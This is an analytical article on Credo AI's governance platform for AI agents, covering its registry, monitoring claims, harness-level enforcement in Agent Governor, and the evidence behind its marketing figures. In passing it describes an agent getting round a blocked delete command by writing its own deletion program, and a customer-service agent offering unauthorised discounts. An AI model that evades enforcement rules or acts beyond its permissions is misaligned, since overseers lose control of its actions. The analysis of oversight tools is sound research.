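Credo AI advertises recording, monitoring and enforcement for AI agents, but a customer who has bought recording does not necessarily have the other two. Suppose the retailer's programmers use a coding agent that must not open the customer database. *Recording* the agent means writing that rule in a registry. *Monitoring* means that software detects when the agent opens the database, and *enforcement* means that software blocks the agent from opening it.

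The Agent Registry mainly records information about AI agents. Aldana (2025) wrote in *The Era of AI Agents Has Arrived* that it stores what each agent can do, what it may access, how independently it works and which decisions it may make. The platform also suggests risks specific to agents, such as failures that spread from one system to the next. One of Aldana's examples is a customer-service agent that settles complaints by offering unauthorised discounts. According to the April 2026 product page, the registry can also map the models, tools and other agents that each agent depends on.

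Shadow AI Discovery is meant to find AI tools that nobody has added to the registry. It connects to the systems where security teams collect their logs, and it reports which AI tools each person uses. It classifies the tools by risk, and the customer decides what to do about them. Kadapatti (2025), in *Shadow AI Discovery*, presented it as an alternative to "simply restricting AI usage".

The release stage of Shadow AI Discovery is unclear. In March 2026, Credo AI's sign-up page, *Join the Shadow AI Discovery Design Partner Program*, still gave the fourth quarter of 2025 as the expected date for general availability. The menu on the company's website has since listed Shadow AI Discovery among the platform's capabilities, but doesn't give a release stage.

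The platform's monitoring abilities are less clear. At the Agent Registry's launch, Aldana promised immediate alerts when an agent behaves unexpectedly or opens something it shouldn't, but did not explain how the platform would detect this. The April 2026 page advertises "continuous evaluation" of *traces* (step-by-step logs of what an agent has done) as a current feature. A month later, however, Aldana and Stewart wrote that continuous monitoring of AI systems in production would come "next". Their account is probably more reliable, since companies seldom describe a finished feature as future work. Credo AI's *Agents Registry*, a product page from July 2026, still advertises alerts and gives no release stage. Even if the alerts work, a log records an action, such as deleting a file, only after it has happened.

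### Stopping an agent

In April 2026 Credo AI listed enforcement as "planned" in two main places, the deployment pipeline and the gateway. A check in the pipeline, the automated steps a company uses to test and release software, could block the release of a system whose controls are incomplete. The gateway, which passes requests between an AI system and the models or tools it uses, could block some of those requests.

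The company then released Agent Governor, which instead puts enforcement inside the *harness*, the software that runs an agent. When the language model outputs a request to open a file or run a command, the harness carries out the request, so it can also block it. *The Agentic Trust Moment* (Singh, 2026) still described governance at gateways as future work on the day of the July launch, and neither Singh nor Aldana mentioned pipelines.

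An administrator chooses a permissive, balanced or strict policy and installs it on one computer or across the company. The harness then checks the policy at set moments, including before and after each use of a tool. Each check has one of four results, which Aldana illustrated with a coding agent that is fixing a security bug under the balanced policy:

| Result | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
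| Allow | The action goes ahead | The agent runs its tests |
| Block | The harness refuses the action | The agent tries a destructive command |
| Escalate | The action waits for a named person | The agent wants to add a risky outside software component |
| Advise | The harness gives the model guidance | The agent receives a suggestion about secure coding |

Agent Governor also records each decision, with the policy in force, the tool involved and the reason.

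Only blocking and escalation are enforcement, because the model may not follow advice. Sherman (2026), in *Agent Governance Configuration*, recommends advice for matters that no exact rule can cover, such as whether a task is worth giving to an agent. Credo AI's *Agent Governor* product page states that an agent "cannot reason around a rule that's wired into its harness", but this holds only for actions the rule recognises. If a rule blocks the usual command for deleting files, an agent might still write a short program that deletes them, unless the rule catches that too.

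Sherman argues for using the harness because a gateway can monitor only the traffic that passes through it. A gateway for outside tools, for example, would miss a command that the agent runs on an employee's laptop, while the harness handles both. But this approach works only if the harness lets customers insert checks. Sherman counts 30 types of event in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 10 in OpenAI's Codex, and concedes that most agents, especially those built into other applications, offer few such controls or none. If the retailer bought a customer-service agent of that kind, Agent Governor could not stop it from offering a discount.

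In July 2026, Agent Governor worked only with Claude Code, and Credo AI listed Codex, Cursor and Microsoft Copilot as "in development". Credo AI describes Agent Governor as a beta service that is not generally available and has no guaranteed level of service.

Aldana wrote that Agent Governor installs "the governance your organization has already approved". At launch, however, customers could only choose from Credo AI's ready-made policies, and the product page listed writing or uploading their own as "coming soon". Even if the retailer's registry and Policy Pack contained its rule about the customer database, Agent Governor could not yet use that rule to block an agent's actions.

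### Support for an outside standard

In September 2026 Credo AI announced support for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers security, safety, reliability and data privacy. Certification involves an audit and *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, according to *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a page by the British standards body BSI. Credo AI described its part as "a stronger path to independent audit", so the platform helps a company prepare for certification, but the certificate has to come from an auditor. AIUC, the organisation behind the standard, accredits the auditors.

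## What evidence is there that the platform works?

Most of the published evidence about Credo AI's platform comes from the company itself, unlike an AIUC-1 certificate. It consists of customer stories and headline figures, nearly all about speed and organisation. Outside analysts have compared the platform with its competitors. It is harder to determine whether the platform makes customers' AI systems less harmful.

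### What customers report

One case concerns a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers. Regulators and customers wanted to know whether its models were biased, and it managed the whole assessment in Excel. According to *Credo AI Governance Platform* (2024), an entry in the OECD's public catalogue of AI tools, the reinsurer worked with Credo AI to turn its internal rules into custom Policy Packs. Its governance team could then follow each model on the platform instead of searching through spreadsheets and Word documents.

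Credo AI's own account, *Standardizing & Streamlining Algorithmic Bias Assessment in the Insurance Industry*, adds that the reinsurer built Lens, the testing package, into the software that assembles its models. Every new model went through the required bias and performance tests, and the results reached the platform automatically. This was an improvement because data scientists could no longer forget to run the bias test. But neither account gives the hours per report before or after, or mentions a model that the reinsurer changed because of a test. Credo AI had archived Lens by June 2024, when the catalogue entry appeared, so a new customer copying this setup would have relied on unmaintained software.

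The catalogue entry lists shortcomings in bias testing, which needs data on protected characteristics such as race. Privacy laws can make that data hard to collect and keep. The reinsurer could compile it only once a quarter, so it tested its models on data that was three months old. A company without such data can ask people to guess each person's characteristics or have software infer them, but both methods can add bias.

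The OECD's *Credo AI Policy Packs* (2024) describes an unnamed start-up that matches people with jobs and reached "full compliance" with New York's hiring law in two months. The start-up is almost certainly AdeptID, since Credo AI's *Beyond Compliance* tells the same story about AdeptID. Doria's *Local Law No. 144* (2023) explains that AdeptID's data scientists used Lens to test a tool that picks out promising candidates for apprenticeships. Credo AI then checked the resulting report and called this a "third-party review".

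That label is generous, because Credo AI had supplied the testing software and helped write the Policy Pack, and AdeptID was its customer. "Full compliance" is also too strong, because the law's duties fall on employers, and a vendor such as AdeptID can only help them comply. None of the three accounts gives the tool's impact ratios, which a job applicant might want to know. The start-up did have self-reported demographic data, but the catalogue entry warns that such data can be incomplete or wrong, partly because people fear discrimination.

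Neither catalogue entry has a named author. The OECD published both together with the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a collection from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The department invites organisations to submit their own cases and warns that inclusion is not an endorsement. Parts of the entry about the reinsurer match Credo AI's web page almost word for word, so Credo AI very probably wrote it.

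Mastercard is the best-known customer to put its name to an account of using the platform. Credo AI published the account, and Mastercard lists it on its *Artificial intelligence* page. Mastercard had hundreds of generative-AI use cases to review, and wrote an intake questionnaire based on its own view of risk. The platform used the answers to set each use case's risk category and to notify reviewers from seven departments, including security, legal and brand. Vendors submitted evidence through a portal. Andrew Reiskind, Mastercard's chief data officer, said the company could now manage AI risk "with better speed and scale than ever before", but the account includes no figures for either.

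It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the software. Dataversity's *Case Study* reports a talk by John Hearty, who leads AI governance at Mastercard. His team had only five specialists, and the number of AI systems it had to assess doubled every year until 2024, when it grew by 60%. Hearty credited good relations with other departments, a bias-testing tool that his team built with Mastercard's developers, and a scorecard that product owners complete before anyone builds a system or signs a contract. The article doesn't mention Credo AI. The scorecard may well run on Credo AI's platform, but a team this well organised would probably have made progress with other software too.

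Credo AI's shorter case studies provide less evidence. *Unifying AI Governance Across Global Operations at Scale* describes an energy company with more than 500 AI use cases, and *Establishing Lifecycle AI Risk Management for Defense Operations* describes a defence contractor with more than 100. Both give the number of systems under governance, but neither names the customer or reports what happened to any of those systems. The only customer quotation on either page is from Reiskind of Mastercard.

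### Ten times faster than what?

Credo AI also advertises figures for the time and work that customers save. To check one of these figures, a buyer would need to know how many customers it covers, what baseline the company used, and how the company measured the savings.

| Claim | Who reported it | Compared with | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance 10 times faster | AdeptID's chief data scientist | Doing it "manually", with no time given | None |
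| Compliance with New York's law "3x faster and cheaper" | Credo AI, about AdeptID | Consultants, with no time or price given | None |
| Review time cut by 60% | Head of AI risk at an unnamed biotech company | "Decks and spreadsheets", with no time given | None |
| Manual governance work cut by 60% | Credo AI | Not stated | None |
| Intake cut from hours to minutes | Unnamed "design partners" | Not stated beyond "hours" | None |

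The tenfold figure seems to come from one person. Brian DeAngelis of AdeptID said that the platform sped up his company's work on the EU AI Act "by at least 10x", a remark published in August 2025 in *Credo AI Named a Leader in The Forrester Wave™* (Jana, 2025). By April 2026 Credo AI was advertising "10x Faster Compliance" for the EU AI Act and for American and international standards. The same number appears on the page for GAIA, Credo AI's drafting assistant, where the company credits it to design partners. They may have measured it independently, but Credo AI has not published any such measurements.

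AdeptID's quick result was also less than the headline suggests. Credo AI's *How (And Why) AdeptID Achieved EU AI Act Compliance for Talent Matching* reports "100% compliance readiness" for one use case, but lists registration in the EU's database and CE marking (the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules) among the items to watch. AdeptID had its documents in order, which is useful, but it still had steps to take.

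The 60% figure is stranger because its meaning changes from one use to the next. The biotech manager quoted by Credo AI was talking about the time a review takes. In Credo AI's *The AI Governance Advisory and Platform Behind the World's Most Trusted Enterprises*, 60% is the reduction in "manual governance workload", and an unnamed financial company reports 60% less "governance friction", which has no obvious unit. A shorter review doesn't necessarily mean less work. If a file spends nine days of a ten-day review waiting for someone to open it, better notifications could cut the review by 60%, to four days, without reducing anyone's workload.

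GAIA can plausibly draft intake answers in minutes. Credo AI does not say whether its claim includes the time people need to check them, and it gives no error rate.

### How analysts and users rate the platform

Forrester, a research firm that compares business software, named Credo AI a "Leader" among AI governance products in the third quarter of 2025. Credo AI received the top score of 5 on 12 criteria, including policy management, compliance audits and testing workflows. Forrester analyst Michele Goetz wrote that the company had the highest adoption rate among large global enterprises.

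Collibra, one of the ten vendors in the comparison, lists all 19 of Forrester's criteria. The seven missing from Credo AI's list of top scores are:

- running models in operation ("ModelOps/AIOps");
- AI observability, meaning the ability to see how AI systems behave in use;
- monitoring of how much people use AI;
- integration with other software;
- data governance;
- the vendor's roadmap;
- pricing.

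Credo AI's April 2026 product page advertised "100% Forrester Perfect Scores", but the company received perfect scores on only 12 of 19 criteria, or 63%. It presumably scored lower on the other seven, though it quotes only Forrester's praise. Of these, observability is the most important gap for anyone who wants to know what an AI system does after its approval.

Gartner, another research firm, was less enthusiastic. In June 2026 it published its first Magic Quadrant for these platforms, a chart that places vendors by their vision and their ability to carry it out. Credo AI announced in *AI Governance finally has a Magic Quadrant* that Gartner had named it a "Visionary", a category for vendors that do better on vision than on execution. IBM led the field. According to OneTrust's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026 Report*, Credo AI was in the lower part of the Visionaries,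 below OneTrust. OneTrust is a competitor, but it was describing a published chart.

A companion report, Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), rated 13 vendors on 13 capabilities, such as evidence collection and audit trails, and on their suitability for four uses. Holistic AI says it scored highest, 3.90 out of 5, for AI risk and compliance, the use closest to Credo AI's main business. Gartner warns readers that its publications are opinions, not statements of fact.

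User reviews add almost no evidence. In May 2026, G2's *Credo AI Reviews* had a description from the vendor and a list of features, but no rating. In June, Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Governance Platforms Reviews and Ratings* listed 54 products, and Credo AI was not among the 18 that had ratings. The lack of ratings is weak evidence against the platform, since even Microsoft's product, which had the most, had only 11.

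These ratings all assess a product and its vendor, but not whether customers' AI systems discriminate less, leak less data or make fewer mistakes. Academic research has a similar gap. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications evaluating 27 tools. Most of the evaluations tested whether a tool was easy to use, often in small laboratory studies, and not whether it changed how people built AI.

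A large customer could test whether the platform works. The energy company, for example, could have put a randomly chosen half of its 500 use cases on the platform first and the rest a year later, with outside testers measuring errors and bias in both halves during that year. None of Credo AI's published cases reports a test close to this.

### Can a complete file hide an unsafe system?

The main objection to governance software is that a complete file proves only that people followed a procedure. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a paper on turning the EU AI Act's requirements into automatic checks, gives the example of a document that reports that a model makes things up 3% of the time, and still gives that figure after the rate rises to 9% in everyday use. Similarly, the control for the German retailer's chatbot could remain "Completed" while the chatbot made mistakes at nearly twice the permitted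 rate of 5%.

A control can also fail because nobody carries it out. Credo AI staff published a Unified Control Framework in 2025, with as many risks and controls as the platform's rebuilt library. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) calls it the most mature work of its kind but notes that it does not cover independent verification of the controls. A control may match the right regulation perfectly and still be "silently unenforced". The paper promotes its own framework to fill this gap, but Credo AI's staff stated the limitation themselves.

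*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, argues that a large amount of irrelevant or incorrect documentation can be worse than none. Companies have a motive to produce it because customers and regulators see the documents but rarely the harm. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) makes this point about AI vendors, who can appear compliant without reducing harm. On Credo AI's platform, a customer who wants a clean record can enter flattering answers.

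There is also a good argument for the platform. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), by auditors at Eticas, calls poor governance "the primary failure mode in real incidents". In their experience, AI systems discriminate because nobody had to test them for fairness before launch, not because bias is impossible to fix. If that is right, software that makes someone run the test could prevent a good deal of harm, even if much of the other documentation is routine.

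Credo AI responds to the objection by saying that its platform has moved beyond static documents. It advertises "Continuous assessment. Not point-in-time", evidence that comes directly from other software, and support for independent audits.

The reply is strongest on measured evidence, such as the reinsurer's bias test. Nobody had to remember to run the test or copy out the result, which removes two common sources of error. But people still chose the test and the data, and an automatic result can be the wrong one to look at. In 2023 the World Privacy Forum, a research group, reviewed 18 AI governance tools used by governments and international bodies and found that more than a third included faulty ways of measuring or fixing AI systems, according to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*. The review did not cover Credo AI's product, but the company's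 customers face the same difficulty of choosing a suitable measure.

Continuous monitoring would solve the chatbot's problem if it worked as advertised. But Credo AI's announcements conflict on whether the feature is finished, and in its response to the Magic Quadrant the company argued that security software should inspect live traffic and send signals to the governance platform. Gartner's definition of the category goes further and requires automatic enforcement while AI is running. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), an analyst report that covers 46 vendors including Credo AI, similarly calls a registry without enforcement "an incomplete control system". If the work were divided as Credo AI proposes, the retailer would need another program to detect the 9% error rate, and someone would have to connect that program to the platform.

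An independent auditor could catch what the retailer's own staff missed, provided the auditor tests the chatbot as well as reading its file. Credo AI lists the audit firm Schellman among its partners, and AIUC-1 certification includes adversarial testing. An independent audit is probably the best answer to the objection, but the assurance then comes mainly from the auditor's tests.

Someone on an online effective altruism forum asked a Credo AI employee how the company might prevent existential risk from misaligned AI, the risk that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend could destroy humanity or its future. The employee, who was recruiting data scientists to work on Lens, wrote "I don't know honestly" about whether the work would guard against this risk. But the employee also said that many companies released models with barely any testing, and that making thorough tests easy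 to run was "hugely important".

Credo AI does not sell its platform as protection against existential risk, so the answer does not count against the product. The employee hoped that companies that learn to test for fairness would find it easier to test for other things later, especially if AI advances gradually. In the same discussion, the employee wrote that a science of AI governance would require knowing which company policies work better, and that Credo AI was "far (far!) away" from having that kind of detail.
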